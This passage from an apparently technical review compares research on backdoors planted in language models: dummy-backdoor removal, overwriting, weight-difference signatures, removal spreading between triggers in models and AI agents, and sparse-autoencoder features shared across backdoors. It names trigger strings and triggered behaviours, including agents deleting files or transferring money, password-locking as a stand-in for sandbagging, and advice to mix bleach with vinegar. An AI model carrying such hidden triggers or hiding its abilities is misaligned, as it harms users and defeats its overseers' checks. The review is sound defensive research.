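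The researchers acknowledge that four requests are very few, but a hundred would not have helped much, because this control doesn't change the output that matters most here, which is whether the model complies or refuses. In their example, one reply describes a script for creating fake social media accounts and the other writes the script in code, so the model complies in both cases.

The second control is better because it holds compliance constant and varies its cause. The researchers used Greedy Coordinate Gradient to find suffixes that jailbreak the same model, then selected 16 requests for which the suffix and both triggers produced closely matching replies (similarity scores of at least 0.85). In the middle and later layers, the activation changes caused by the two triggers were more similar to each other than either was to the change caused by the suffix. If the activations depended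 only on the upcoming reply, all three changes should have been equally similar.

The two backdoors therefore share something that the jailbreak lacks, but the explanation may be mundane. Both backdoors came from the same training run, with the same kind of data and the same small set of trainable weights. The jailbreak suffix also always sits at the end of the request, close to the token where the researchers measured the activations, while the trigger words appear at random positions. Sixteen requests can establish a gap only for this model and this pair of triggers, which are both nonsense strings. The researchers did not run a similar jailbreak comparison for the more surprising similarity, between a word and a style or a syntactic template.

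### A dummy with a different goal

The study's most important experiment for an auditor largely failed. Iwahana and colleagues used "BadMagic" to plant a dummy backdoor with a different goal, beginning replies to harmless requests with "You are stupid". The hidden backdoor still used the random string to make the model answer harmful requests. They planted both in one training run and then removed the dummy as before.

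| Model | Insult dummy, before and after | Hidden backdoor, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% → 1.0% | 79.8% → 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.5% → 2.0% | 82.8% → 48.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% → 0.5% | 82.8% → 83.8% |

The researchers conclude that the procedure "barely reduces" the hidden backdoor's attack success rate. This is true for Mistral, but in Qwen the rate fell by 34 percentage points, about two fifths. Qwen's helpfulness score also fell from 5.3 to 4.3, so general damage to the model may explain some of the drop. When the dummy shared the hidden backdoor's goal, however, the rate fell to 2% or less in all three models with the same two triggers.

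The failure is harder to interpret because the two experiments differ in more than the goal. The researchers trained the model on refusals to remove a dummy backdoor that produced harmful answers, but on ordinary polite replies to remove the one that produced insults. The polite replies gave the model no practice at refusing, and that alone might let a hidden backdoor survive if it works by suppressing refusal.

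Results for other goals suggest that training on refusals is not the whole explanation. When the hidden backdoor and the dummy both produced the insult, removing the dummy from Mistral reduced the hidden backdoor's ASR from 98.5% to zero for the style trigger and from 96% to 3% for the syntax trigger. This removal involved no training on refusals. However, the insult is a fixed phrase, so the model only had to unlearn one way of starting a reply.

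A third goal, making the model give wrong answers to school mathematics questions, avoids both problems because it involves neither refusal nor a fixed phrase. Removing the dummy raised Llama's accuracy with the hidden trigger from 2% to 70.5%, close to the 72% it scored without a trigger. The triggers were again two nonsense strings, but the result makes it more likely that removal transfers between backdoors with the same goal in general, not just between those that suppress refusal.

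The failed transfer between goals shows that a defender can't rely on this procedure without knowing the attacker's goal, though different triggers could still share a "triggered" state that comes before the choice of behaviour. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummies with different goals, which would take more computing and might make the model less helpful. Planting and removing one takes less than nine minutes on a single graphics processor, so the main obstacle would be guessing the right goals.

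### Overwriting a backdoor

Three other defences also assume that backdoors have something in common, and two of them seem to succeed where the insult dummy failed. *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) looks for the common element in activations, while *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026) and *Plato's Form* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) look for it in the weights. The table shows cases where the defender's known backdoors cause different behaviour from the hidden one.

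| Study | Known behaviour | Hidden behaviour | ASR before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iwahana and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Fixed insult | Harmful answers | 79.8% → 61.6% |
| Lin and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | Reply "What can I say" | "Aha" before the answer | 100% → 0% |
| Chen and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | Wrong labels | Unsafe chat replies | 59.5% → 8.5% |

Lin and colleagues plant two known triggers, such as "Make life better", that both make the model reply "What can I say". During this training, an additional loss pulls the final-layer activations for the two triggers together. They then fine-tune the model to answer correctly when the known triggers are present. Besides the "Aha" backdoor, they test backdoors that make the model misclassify news or answer harmful requests, and report that the attack success rate fell to between 0% and 8.25% in these cases.

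Their explanation is that the new backdoor overwrote the old one, not that the two were alike from the start. After the planting step, the hidden trigger led to "What can I say" instead of its original behaviour, and the second step then corrected the reply for both. The activations fit this account. At layer 17 of Qwen2.5-7B, the old and new triggers still produced different patterns, which converged only in the final layer, where the model was preparing the same words for all of them.

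The researchers also disrupted attention heads one at a time to find the layers each trigger depended on. In a model that answered harmful requests after the word "CalatheaOrnata", disrupting heads in layers 5 and 11 reduced the ASR by 97% before the planting step but by only about 20% after it. By then, layers 4, 6 and 7 had become critical. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence of a shared pathway. If they are right, the old trigger joined that pathway during the defence, since it had used different layers before.

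The old trigger may also produce the new reply because that reply became attached to an internal state that every trigger already produced, which would be real sharing at the carrying step. Or the model might have learned to write "What can I say" after any phrase that seems out of place. Testing an out-of-place phrase that had never been a trigger would distinguish the two explanations. Some overwriting also occurred in Iwahana and colleagues' work without any special loss. In Mistral, planting a word-triggered dummy backdoor for the insult reduced the attack success rate of a hidden syntax backdoor with the same goal from 96% to 32%, before any removal.

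### A signature in the weights

Li and Kim first tested which weight changes a backdoor needs. In a poisoned Llama-2-7B-Chat, the backdoor still worked after they reset the attention modules to their values before poisoning, but it disappeared when they reset the MLPs instead. They had to reset at least 12 consecutive MLPs to remove it, and it survived when they shuffled the MLP changes between layers.

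This is compatible with the finding of Yu and colleagues that deleting a few attention heads can disable a backdoor, because the two experiments remove different things. Li and Kim undid only what poisoning had changed, so the heads could still move information about the trigger as they had before poisoning. The original model's attention may already detect an odd word well enough, and the MLPs may learn how to respond to it. The changes work in any order, which suggests that many layers learned much the same association, using directions in the residual stream that all layers share.

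To find what backdoors have in common, Li and Kim plant several new ones in separate copies of the suspicious model, each with its own trigger and behaviour. They also train a clean counterpart of each copy on the same data without the poisoned examples. The difference

Δ = (weights of the poisoned copy) − (weights of its clean counterpart)

isolates what the poisoned examples contributed. Components that change consistently across the copies form the "backdoor signature". The defender deletes or resets these in the suspicious model, then fine-tunes it briefly to restore fluency.

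Li and Kim report that this works against backdoors for slanted sentiment, unwanted refusals and inserted code. How much it reveals about shared mechanisms depends on which behaviours the defender plants. In their explanatory example, the hidden trigger leads to "You are stupid!" and the planted ones lead to insults such as "You are garbage!" and "You are trash!" A signature made from the planted backdoors might only identify the weights that produce insults.

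Chen and colleagues provide the clearest test across behaviours. They subtracted weights in the same way and averaged the differences from many simulated attacks into "prototypes". The simulated backdoors all caused wrong labels in classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a film review. They then applied these prototypes to chat models with quite different backdoors, including one with a trigger spread over several turns of a conversation. For that backdoor, the ASR fell from 59.5% to 8.5% in Llama-3-8B and from 77% to 6% in Mistral-7B. For two other chat backdoors, it fell from at least 80% to 9% or less.

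The way the method edits the weights offers another explanation. It takes the difference between the suspicious model and the original model it was fine-tuned from, and splits the difference for each weight matrix into components. It then shrinks the components that align with the prototype, usually by 90% to 100%, and adds what remains back to the original weights. Shrinking every component to zero would restore the original model, which has no backdoor.

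In the classification experiments, reverting to the original model would have visibly reduced accuracy, because fine-tuning had taught the model its task. The prototypes did well in these experiments. On film reviews, for example, one backdoor's ASR in Llama fell from 100% to 4.4% while accuracy fell only from 95.7% to 91.3%, although no prototype came from that dataset. But the simulated and hidden backdoors both caused wrong labels, so this is transfer between tasks more than between behaviours.

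The chat experiments have no such safeguard, because the original models could already chat. In Mistral, the score on clean conversations rose from 55% to 87.5% when the defence removed the multi-turn backdoor, as would be expected if the defence had largely undone the fine-tuning. Shrinking an equal number of randomly chosen components would show whether the prototype was locating the backdoor. Chen and colleagues did find that the choice of prototype matters for classification. A version that did not subtract the clean model left ASRs of 46% to 74% on film reviews. Prototypes from related tasks worked better, lowering the ASR by a further 3 to 8 points, so at least part of what the prototypes capture is specific to the task.

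## Removing one backdoor out of eight

Training a model to ignore one trigger can also disable backdoors with quite different effects. Bouger and colleagues planted eight backdoors in one model and removed them one at a time. Removing a trigger for German or for lower-case text also stopped a trigger for French. By contrast, the dummy-backdoor defence of Iwahana and colleagues worked much less well when the backdoors had different goals. The triggers' similar form may explain some of the spread in Bouger and colleagues' model, since all eight consist of three rare words. But in a study of AI agents, removal also spread between triggers as different as a city name and a formal writing style, though the training examples may have linked those backdoors.

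### Eight backdoors in one model

The eight backdoors form four pairs, and each has its own trigger.

| Class | Behaviours | Example of a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Continue in French, or in German | "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" (French) |
| Sentiment | Describe something positive, or something negative | "Komerbi Gigil Iksuarpok" (negative) |
| Fixed sentence | Write "MY NAME IS BOB", or "MY NAME IS ALICE" | "Toska Meraki Tartle" (Bob) |
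| Letter case | Write only in capitals, or only in lower case | "Pluie Sakura Ondas" (lower case) |

The researchers planted all eight backdoors together in two Llama 3 models and two Qwen3 models by continuing their pretraining for 50 steps on educational web pages. Each trigger appeared in 1% of the texts, after the first 25 to 50 words, and was followed by the matching behaviour. The 1B and 8B Gaperon models already had French and German triggers from their original pretraining, so the researchers added only the other six.

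To remove one backdoor, the researchers trained a copy of the model for 20 more steps on similar pages. They inserted that backdoor's trigger into 1% of the pages but left the text after it unchanged, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. They trained a control copy on pages without triggers. They then tried every trigger on 1,000 new texts and checked the next 25 tokens for the triggered behaviour.

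All eight removal runs therefore trained the model in the same behavior, writing ordinary English after three odd words. If one removal spreads to other backdoors and another doesn't, the difference must come mainly from how the model had learned the two removed backdoors.

### Which removals spread

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German trigger or either letter-case trigger suppressed the French one. The other removals had much less effect on it, and removing "bob" left it almost intact. Most of these effects ran in both directions. For example, removing the French trigger also suppressed the letter-case ones. All the backdoors kept working in the control run, which rules out ordinary forgetting as the cause.

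The fixed-sentence backdoors, "Bob" and "alice", were the exception and still had an average ASR near 100% after the researchers removed backdoors of other classes. Removing one of these two had some effect on other backdoors, and they affected each other unequally. Bouger and colleagues suggest that fixed-sentence backdoors may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism, which the other removals do not change enough to disable.

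The training data suggest a simpler explanation. "MY NAME IS BOB" is the same in every poisoned example, so the model can learn it firmly. Unlearning it may also require only a small change, because the model only has to stop one sentence from starting, while the French backdoor affects every word that follows. The failed transfer that Iwahana and colleagues reported also involved removing a fixed phrase, an insult.

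In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the French or the positive-sentiment backdoor suppressed the other backdoors more when the researchers raised the learning rate or inserted the trigger into more of the texts. A removal that didn't suppress the others after 20 steps of mild training might therefore have done so with longer or stronger training.

General damage to the model is an unlikely explanation, because Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.6% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, with all eight backdoors in place and between 62.1% and 62.7% after each removal. However, none of the benchmarks measures whether the model can still continue French text in French, an ability that removing the German trigger might have weakened.

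The link between language and letter case is the most informative result. French prose and lower-case English have little in common as outputs, so the overlap probably comes earlier, when the model recognizes the trigger or carries that information forward.

The 8B Gaperon model provides a second case. Removing the lower-case backdoor, which the researchers had just planted, weakened French and German triggers that dated from pretraining. Removing either language trigger also affected the lower-case one. Removing one backdoor can therefore affect another even when the two were learned in different training runs.

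### The Cross Activation Shift Distance

Bouger and colleagues propose that removal spreads when two removals change the model in similar ways. To measure the similarity, they introduce the Cross Activation Shift Distance, or CASD. For each attention head and each MLP, they compare the output at the last token of a triggered text before and after a removal. The shift of component c under removal i is

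s(i, c) = average over texts x of [1 − cos(h₀(c, x), hᵢ(c, x))],

where h₀ is the component's output in the backdoored model and hᵢ is its output after the removal. A shift of zero means that the direction of the output did not change. The distance between removals i and j is the sum of the differences over all components:

CASD(i, j) = Σ over c of |s(i, c) − s(j, c)|.

Suppose a model has three components, and removing the French backdoor shifts them by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 on texts with the French trigger. If removing the German backdoor shifts them by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 on the same texts, the CASD is 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2. Before the German removal begins, its shifts are all zero, so the CASD is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9.

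The researchers tracked this distance through every removal run and compared it with the surviving ASR. Spearman's rank correlation between the two, which is 1 when the checkpoints fall in the same order by both measures, was 0.929 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.721 in the 8B Gaperon model.

The correlations behind these summary figures vary widely between backdoors. In the Gaperon model, the correlation was 0.88 for the German backdoor but only 0.37 for the negative-sentiment one. For "bob" it was undefined, because the attack success rate never changed. In Llama-3.2-1B, the correlation was 0.875 with all backdoors pooled, but the separate correlations for the six backdoors the model had learned well averaged only 0.73.

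The relationship also appeared to have a threshold. The French backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B kept working until the distance fell to about 300, and then its ASR dropped sharply. If the sum covers each of that model's 1,024 heads and 32 MLPs, 300 corresponds to an average difference of about 0.28 per component. Removals that didn't spread to other backdoors, such as that of "bob", never reduced the distance enough. In Gaperon, the threshold was higher for the two backdoors from pretraining than for those added later.

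CASD compares how much each component changed and ignores the direction, so two removals can have a low CASD without having changed the same mechanism. If a head's output is (1, 0) before training, one removal could turn it to (0, 1) and another to (0, −1). Both shifts equal 1, so this head adds nothing to the distance even though the two removals turned its output in opposite directions. The researchers acknowledge that CASD is only a proxy.

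The comparison is also somewhat circular, because CASD uses activations at the last token of the trigger, where any successful removal must change what the late layers do. A low distance may therefore partly reflect that the backdoor has stopped working. Recalculating CASD from early layers alone would show whether the removals also resemble each other before the model prepares its output.

The correlation is also partly built into the experiment. Every run starts from the same model, with the same large distance and high ASR, so a run in which both fall produces a strong correlation whatever the cause. The threshold may come from the scoring, because the researchers always took the model's most likely next token. The chance of a French word could fall gradually from 95% to 55% without changing the output, which would switch abruptly to English once an English word became more likely.

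### Learning to ignore three odd words

The most serious objection is that a removal run could teach the model to ignore any phrase of three rare words in otherwise normal text, since every trigger has that form. Bouger and colleagues raise this possibility. They gave all the triggers the same form to make the backdoors comparable, so the results may not hold for triggers with a different length, form or position.

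In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B to misclassify texts containing "James Bond". "James" alone caused the error 43% of the time, against a base rate of about 20%. When they also trained the model on triggers whose words it represents similarly, the figure rose to 71%, but with dissimilar triggers it stayed at 43%. A model can therefore merge similar triggers into one broad category. However, those triggers all led to the same error, while the eight triggers in the removal study lead to eight different behaviours, so the model must still tell them apart.

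A simple version of the objection cannot explain the results for "bob". If each removal taught the model to ignore three rare words, removing "bob" should have disabled the French backdoor as effectively as removing the German one did. The fixed-sentence backdoors should also have disappeared. The model may have learned the rule only partially, enough to disable weakly established backdoors but not firmly established ones.

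In one small test on Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers replaced the trigger for positive sentiment with ten owl emojis and kept the three-word trigger for French. Removing the French backdoor barely affected the emoji one, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. Some transfer therefore occurs even when the triggers take different forms. The test is hard to interpret beyond that, because these two backdoors had affected each other little in the main experiment. Pairing French with an emoji trigger for lower-case text would have been more informative.

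In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) tested a wider range of triggers. They trained models on data that contained an attacker's backdoor, which produced either insults or unjustified refusals, and four defensive triggers, such as "mn", which produced strings of random words. They then trained the models to answer normally when a defensive trigger appeared. The table shows how often the attacker's trigger still produced insults in Llama-2-7B after this defence and after ordinary fine-tuning on the same 128 clean examples.

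| Attacker's trigger | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | Defensive triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token "cf" | 83.5% | 80.3% | 0.9% |
| Syntactic template | 96.3% | 94.5% | 0.0% |
| "I watched this 3D movie." | 96.3% | 91.3% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o's writing style | 83.5% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

Removal clearly spread from two-letter tokens to a syntactic template and a full sentence, and from random words to insults. Clean fine-tuning alone nearly removed the style backdoor, so that result is weak evidence about transfer. The model might still have learned a broad rule to ignore anything out of place, rather than a narrow one about short tokens.

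Kim and Lee also included a control for odd text. They found the plane that contains most of the change the attacker's trigger causes in the last layer's activations, then measured how much of another trigger's change lies in that plane. In the model with the "cf" backdoor for insults, the overlap was 43% for the defensive triggers and 47% for "zxfv", a meaningless string that the model had never seen in training. The oddness of the tokens is therefore enough to explain the overlap between rare-token triggers.

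For the syntactic backdoor that caused refusals, the defensive triggers overlapped by 39%, compared with 14% for a harmless paraphrase. This looks like better evidence of a shared mechanism, but the paraphrase contained no odd token. Kim and Lee did not compare "zxfv" with the syntactic trigger, so the presence of an odd token could still explain the difference.

Their defence also failed abruptly when they used more triggers. In Qwen3-1.7B, four defensive triggers reduced the ASR to 0.5% or less for all four attacks, but six left it between 39% and 97%. With six, the "cf" backdoor worked 79% of the time, up from 7% without any defence. Kim and Lee suggest that so many triggers taught the model to respond specially to any anomaly. If so, planting the defensive triggers helped to create the shared mechanism, but this doesn't explain why the later training could undo it with four triggers and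 not with six.

### Unlike triggers in AI agents

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. They gave Qwen3-8B simulated tasks in banking, office work and daily life. The triggers were the user's location, a range of internet (IP) addresses, the language of the request and a formal writing style, and none of them used the three-word template. When a trigger was present, the agent would delete a file, transfer money, email an outsider or take some other harmful action.

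The researchers planted two to four backdoors at once and trained the model to ignore one of them. Across nine such sets, this reduced the attack success rate of the other backdoors to below 5% in 52 of 60 cases (87%). Removal therefore spread between quite different triggers, but removing the IP-address backdoor had the least effect on the others, and in one case a French-language trigger for sending money still worked every time.

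They also tested a more realistic order, in which a defender adds a known backdoor, B, to a model that already contains a hidden one, A. The two always had different triggers and different actions. Planting B alone erased A in 56 of 100 cases. A survived fully in 15 cases and partly in 10. In the other 19, the model still detected A's trigger but no longer carried out A's action. Sometimes A's trigger set off B's action instead, much like the overwriting Lin and colleagues described.

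After the model was trained further to ignore B and do the user's task, A's ASR was below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. This figure overstates the effect of this training, because planting B had already weakened or erased A in many of those runs. The study also has no control with the same amount of fine-tuning but without B, so ordinary forgetting may account for some of the erasure.

The training examples may have created much of the shared mechanism. In each one, the agent first announces the trigger, with a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" or "Language trigger detected!", and then carries out the harmful task. Very different triggers therefore lead to nearly identical text before any harm occurs. Training the agent to skip the announcement for one trigger could easily make it skip the announcements for the others.

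The results for triggers of the same type fit this explanation. Two language triggers, for example, have exactly the same announcement. When A and B were of the same type, planting B never left A's own action fully intact. In 19 pairs, the model recognised A's trigger without acting on it. B's action replaced A's at least half the time in 6 of the 10 same-type pairs, but in only 2 of the 9 pairs of different types. Repeating the experiment with backdoors that act without any announcement would show how much transfer remains.

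Removing a backdoor can stop the triggered behaviour even though the model still recognises the trigger. Huang and colleagues also trained some models to announce B's trigger but refuse the harmful task. The models they checked announced the trigger every time and almost never carried out the task. A's attack success rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18 runs.

To check whether models still recognised A, the researchers used the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that an activation in a given layer makes more likely in the output. In one model, A's trigger still produced backdoor-related words in the middle layers after the defence, although the agent behaved normally. They interpret this as a trace of awareness. But in the same model before the defence, such words were also prominent when the prompt contained a harmless address, so their presence does not show that the model recognised the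 trigger.

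## Sparse features found across six triggered behaviours

Removing one backdoor can disable another, but this doesn't show what the two have in common. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for what backdoors share and found five SAE features in Qwen3-8B that changed in more than one backdoored copy of the model. Steering with these features stopped or produced several very different behaviours. This is the broadest claim yet that backdoors share a mechanism, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because no single feature stopped every backdoor and the researchers did not check whether unrelated features would have worked as well.

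### Finding the five features

The study covers six behaviours, with each backdoor in its own copy of a base model.

| Behaviour | What the backdoored model does |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | Answers harmful requests when the trigger is present |
| Refusal | Refuses harmless requests when the trigger is present |
| Password-locking | Refuses every request unless the prompt contains a password |
| Hostile phrase | Replies "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" |
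| Sentiment errors | Gives a review the wrong label, such as "negative" for praise |
| Country-conditioned advice | Gives dangerous advice when the prompt names a certain country |

In an example of the last behaviour, a prompt beginning "Country: Singapore" asks about a child who has swallowed a cleaning product, and the model recommends vinegar if the product was bleach.

In password-locked models, the trigger restores normal behaviour, which is the reverse of the usual pattern. Without the password, the study's model replies that the password is wrong and that it cannot follow the instruction. Such models can stand in for sandbagging, where a model hides its abilities, and one of the study's tables uses that name.

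The researchers planted all six backdoors with LoRA. They planted the sentiment backdoor again with BadEdit, which edits the weights directly to link the trigger to the behaviour, for a total of seven backdoors.

To find the features, they ran the clean base model and a backdoored copy on the same 100 triggered prompts. For each SAE feature i, they computed

Δ(i) = average over triggered prompts of [activation of i in the backdoored model − activation of i in the clean model].

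For each of three source behaviours (jailbreaking, password-locking and the hostile phrase), the researchers ranked the features by the size of this shift in either direction and kept the top ten. Five features appeared in at least two of the three lists. The researchers did not use the other behaviours to select features, so they could use them to test whether the features transfer.

If three lists of ten features were drawn at random from a dictionary of about 65,000, the expected number of shared features would be about 0.005, so five is far above chance. But the researchers trained two of the three source backdoors, the password lock and the hostile phrase, on the same set of ordinary instructions (Stanford Alpaca) with the same LoRA settings, and looked for the features of both on school mathematics questions. A feature common to these two lists could reflect the shared training data,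 settings or type of question. The study doesn't report which lists each of the five features came from.

The SAEs may also have made overlap more likely. Other researchers had trained these standard SAEs on ordinary models, so they have no features for directions that only a backdoor creates. When Antoun and colleagues replaced Gaperon's activations with approximations from some SAEs trained without the triggers, the French trigger worked only 16% of the time and the German one never worked, so the approximations had lost something the triggers depend on. A search with such an SAE may therefore find general features that many backdoors affect and miss whatever is specific to each one.

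### Steering with one feature at a time

Mahmoud and colleagues then steered Qwen3-8B along each feature's direction. The first number in each table cell is the fall in ASR, in percentage points, when they subtracted the feature on triggered prompts. The second is the percentage of clean prompts that led to the target behaviour when they added the feature.

| Backdoor | F3459 | F25828 | F33881 | F40485 | F59906 |
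|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking (source) | 98 / 58 | 89 / 2 | 98 / 44 | 16 / 68 | 56 / 72 |
| Hostile phrase (source) | 100 / 1 | 97 / 98 | 8 / 1 | 3 / 36 | 100 / 47 |
| Password-locking (source) | 0 / 100 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 94 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 83 |
| Refusal | 0 / 1 | 100 / 39 | 44 / 11 | 68 / 5 | 30 / 3 |
| Country-conditioned advice | 14 / 78 | 81 / 0 | 79 / 13 | 8 / 14 | 65 / 29 |
| Sentiment errors, LoRA | 0 / 89 | 0 / 71 | 96 / 76 | 4 / 91 | 0 / 65 |
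| Sentiment errors, BadEdit | 22 / 10 | 5 / 13 | 42 / 30 | 7 / 26 | 3 / 11 |

No single feature is a bottleneck for all these backdoors, because subtracting any one feature leaves some of them working. F33881 comes closest. Subtracting it cut the ASR by 96 points for the LoRA sentiment backdoor, but by only 44 for refusal and 8 for the hostile phrase. Subtracting F25828 stopped refusal completely but had no effect on the LoRA sentiment backdoor. The bottleneck could consist of all five features together, but the researchers report steering with only one at a time.

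A trigger often does not depend on a feature that can produce its behaviour. Adding F3459 led to dangerous advice on 78% of clean prompts and sentiment errors on 89%. Subtracting it reduced triggered dangerous advice by only 14 points and had no effect on refusal or the LoRA sentiment backdoor.

The tests on new behaviours are also less demanding than they seem. The country backdoor is close to the jailbreak, because the researchers tested both on the same harmful requests and scored both with the same safety classifier. The backdoor that refuses harmless requests resembles the password lock, whose output is also a refusal. Only the sentiment backdoors have an output unlike anything in the source set, and only F33881 stopped the LoRA version. Every feature had a weak effect on the BadEdit version, with a fall of at most 42 points. Since the two versions behave the same way, this suggests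 that the features depend partly on how the attacker installed the backdoor.

### Compliance, refusal or broken output

F3459 behaves much like a feature for complying with requests. Adding it made the model answer harmful requests and ignore a missing password, but almost never made it refuse. Subtracting it stopped the jailbreak but did not affect the refusals. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the features may control compliance more than harmfulness. This explanation doesn't fully fit, because subtracting F3459 also stopped the model from producing the hostile phrase.

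Other work has found overlap between backdoors and ordinary refusal. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, planted a backdoor that made Gemma-3-4B reply "You are stupid!" They then edited the weights so that layers 12 to 34 could no longer write along the backdoor's direction. This cut the attack success rate to 5.5%, but harmful responses to ordinary harmful requests rose by 14 percentage points. When they protected four refusal directions during the edit, the rise was about 6 points. Since even a direction for a fixed insult overlapped with refusal, a feature that appears in many backdoors could be part of how the model refuses or complies in general, rather than specific to backdoors.

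F25828 is harder to explain this way. Subtracting it reduced harmful answers by 89 points and unwanted refusals by 100. If the feature only controlled whether the model refuses or complies, subtracting it should have reduced one and increased the other. It might represent something closer to "do what the trigger calls for". Adding it made the model write the hostile phrase on 98% of clean prompts, which general damage to the model would be unlikely to cause. This is the study's best evidence for a specific mechanism, though the hostile phrase was one of the behaviours used to find the feature. Adding the feature almost never led to harmful answers or dangerous advice.

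Subtracting F25828 may also have disrupted the model so much that it neither answered harmful requests properly nor refused harmless ones. The researchers don't report whether steered replies remained coherent or whether steering damaged other abilities. Steering often causes such damage. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), strengthening refusal features in Phi-3 Mini and Llama-3.1-8B reduced unsafe answers but also made the models refuse more safe requests and become less accurate.

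Disruption is a particular concern for the two behaviours that were easiest to produce. A sentiment classifier that always gives the attacker's label would count as fully backdoored, even if its output no longer depended on the reviews. In the LoRA version, all five features caused errors on at least 65% of clean prompts. In the password-locked model, anything that stops the model from giving its fixed wrong-password reply could look like unlocking.

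Harmful answers are also weak evidence that a feature is part of a backdoor, because steering a model for other purposes can produce them. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering Qwen 14B towards "self-awareness" raised its compliance with harmful requests from 4% to 42%. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found that vectors learned from harmless data, for aims such as producing a standard data format, also weakened refusal. F3459 may therefore make a model answer harmful requests without being part of any backdoor.

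Neither the paper nor its appendices include the obvious control of steering with other features at the same strength. In jailbreak tests by Ball and colleagues, steering with a random vector lowered the ASR by 29 to 44 points. Several of the moderate effects in the table are about that size, though the models and steering strengths differ. Falls of 90 points or more are much harder to attribute to the general effect of steering.

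The best control would use features that are active on these prompts but changed little in the backdoored models. Random vectors are too weak a test because many point in directions that later layers hardly use. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) isolates the part of a steering vector that interferes with safety. A further test could remove that part and check whether the five features still control the backdoors. If they did, general effects on refusal could not explain the result.

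### Changes that do not need a trigger

A more basic problem with the feature search is that the backdoored model has had fine-tuning that the clean model has not. This fine-tuning may change a feature on every prompt, with or without a trigger. Both models are given the same triggered prompts, so differences in the text cannot explain the shift, but the fine-tuning could.

Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, used a design that separates these effects. They ran a clean and a poisoned model on both clean and triggered inputs, which gives four activations for each feature. The shift that Mahmoud and colleagues measured can then be split into two parts:

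shift on triggered inputs = shift on clean inputs + extra shift when the trigger is present.

Applying this to four features that Zeng, Niu and colleagues report for Gemma-2-9B shows how much the missing comparison can matter.

| Feature | Clean model, clean / triggered | Poisoned model, clean / triggered | Shift on triggered inputs | Shift on clean inputs | Extra shift with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
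| f117312 | 0.5 / 0.4 | 0.4 / 14.1 | 13.7 | −0.1 | 13.8 |
| f22694 | 15.6 / 14.9 | 13.0 / 0.0 | −14.9 | −2.6 | −12.3 |
| f70759 | 27.6 / 26.1 | 28.7 / 52.9 | 26.8 | 1.1 | 25.7 |
| f837 | 2.8 / 2.8 | 9.5 / 9.8 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.3 |

The last feature shifts considerably on triggered inputs, but almost all of that shift also appears without the trigger. Someone who ranked features only by their shift on triggered inputs would mistake it for a backdoor feature. The same could be true of any of the five features in Qwen3-8B.

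Fine-tuning can leave detectable marks on a model's activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They compared each model's activations with those of its original on the first five tokens of random web text. The average difference revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the text was unrelated to it. When they added this difference to the activations of a model trained to love cats, it answered a request for a joke about a barista with "cozy cat coffee". An AI agent given this evidence and five test prompts identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent with 50 test prompts but without the evidence did so for 39%.

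These traces don't fully explain the overlap between backdoors. They reflect the subject of the training data, so they should differ between backdoors for different behaviours, such as jailbreaking and sentiment errors. Minder and colleagues also found that mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces, and backdoor training normally includes ordinary examples. But the training data for the password lock and the hostile phrase came from the same source, so a common trace is quite plausible for those two.

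Mahmoud and colleagues report one failure that makes it less likely that all fine-tuning shifts the five features. They trained Qwen3-8B on data that paired the year 2027 with Israeli dishes and other years with dishes from elsewhere. The model then favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions dated 2027. The five features did not respond strongly or reliably stop this behaviour, so fine-tuning on this data did not shift them much. Only two features controlled it, both tied to Hebrew text or Israel. A copy of the model fine-tuned on ordinary Alpaca examples would be a closer control, because it would use the same data and settings as several of the backdoors.

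Zeng, Niu and colleagues also found that how a model implements a backdoor depends on how the attacker labels the training examples. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds a trigger to an example and gives it the wrong label. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds triggers only to examples that already correctly have the target label. The researchers selected the SAE features that contributed most to the backdoored answer across three models, three datasets and three kinds of trigger. Features active mainly when a poisoned model received a triggered input made up 47% of those selected for dirty-label backdoors, but only 21% for clean-label ones. The largest group for clean-label backdoors, at 46%, was features that were already active in normal use and tended to become more active.

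The dirty-label and clean-label backdoors had the same triggers and target behaviours, so the training method alone can change which features a backdoor uses. Existing defences tended to work on one kind and not the other. BEEAR reduced the average attack success rate in Llama-3.1-8B to 17% for dirty-label backdoors but left it near 90% for most clean-label ones. The exact reductions are uncertain because the rates without a defence listed for Llama and Qwen in this comparison are the same as Gemma's and differ from those elsewhere in the paper. This discrepancy is too small to explain why different defences worked on different kinds of backdoor.

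### Detecting backdoors with a different behaviour

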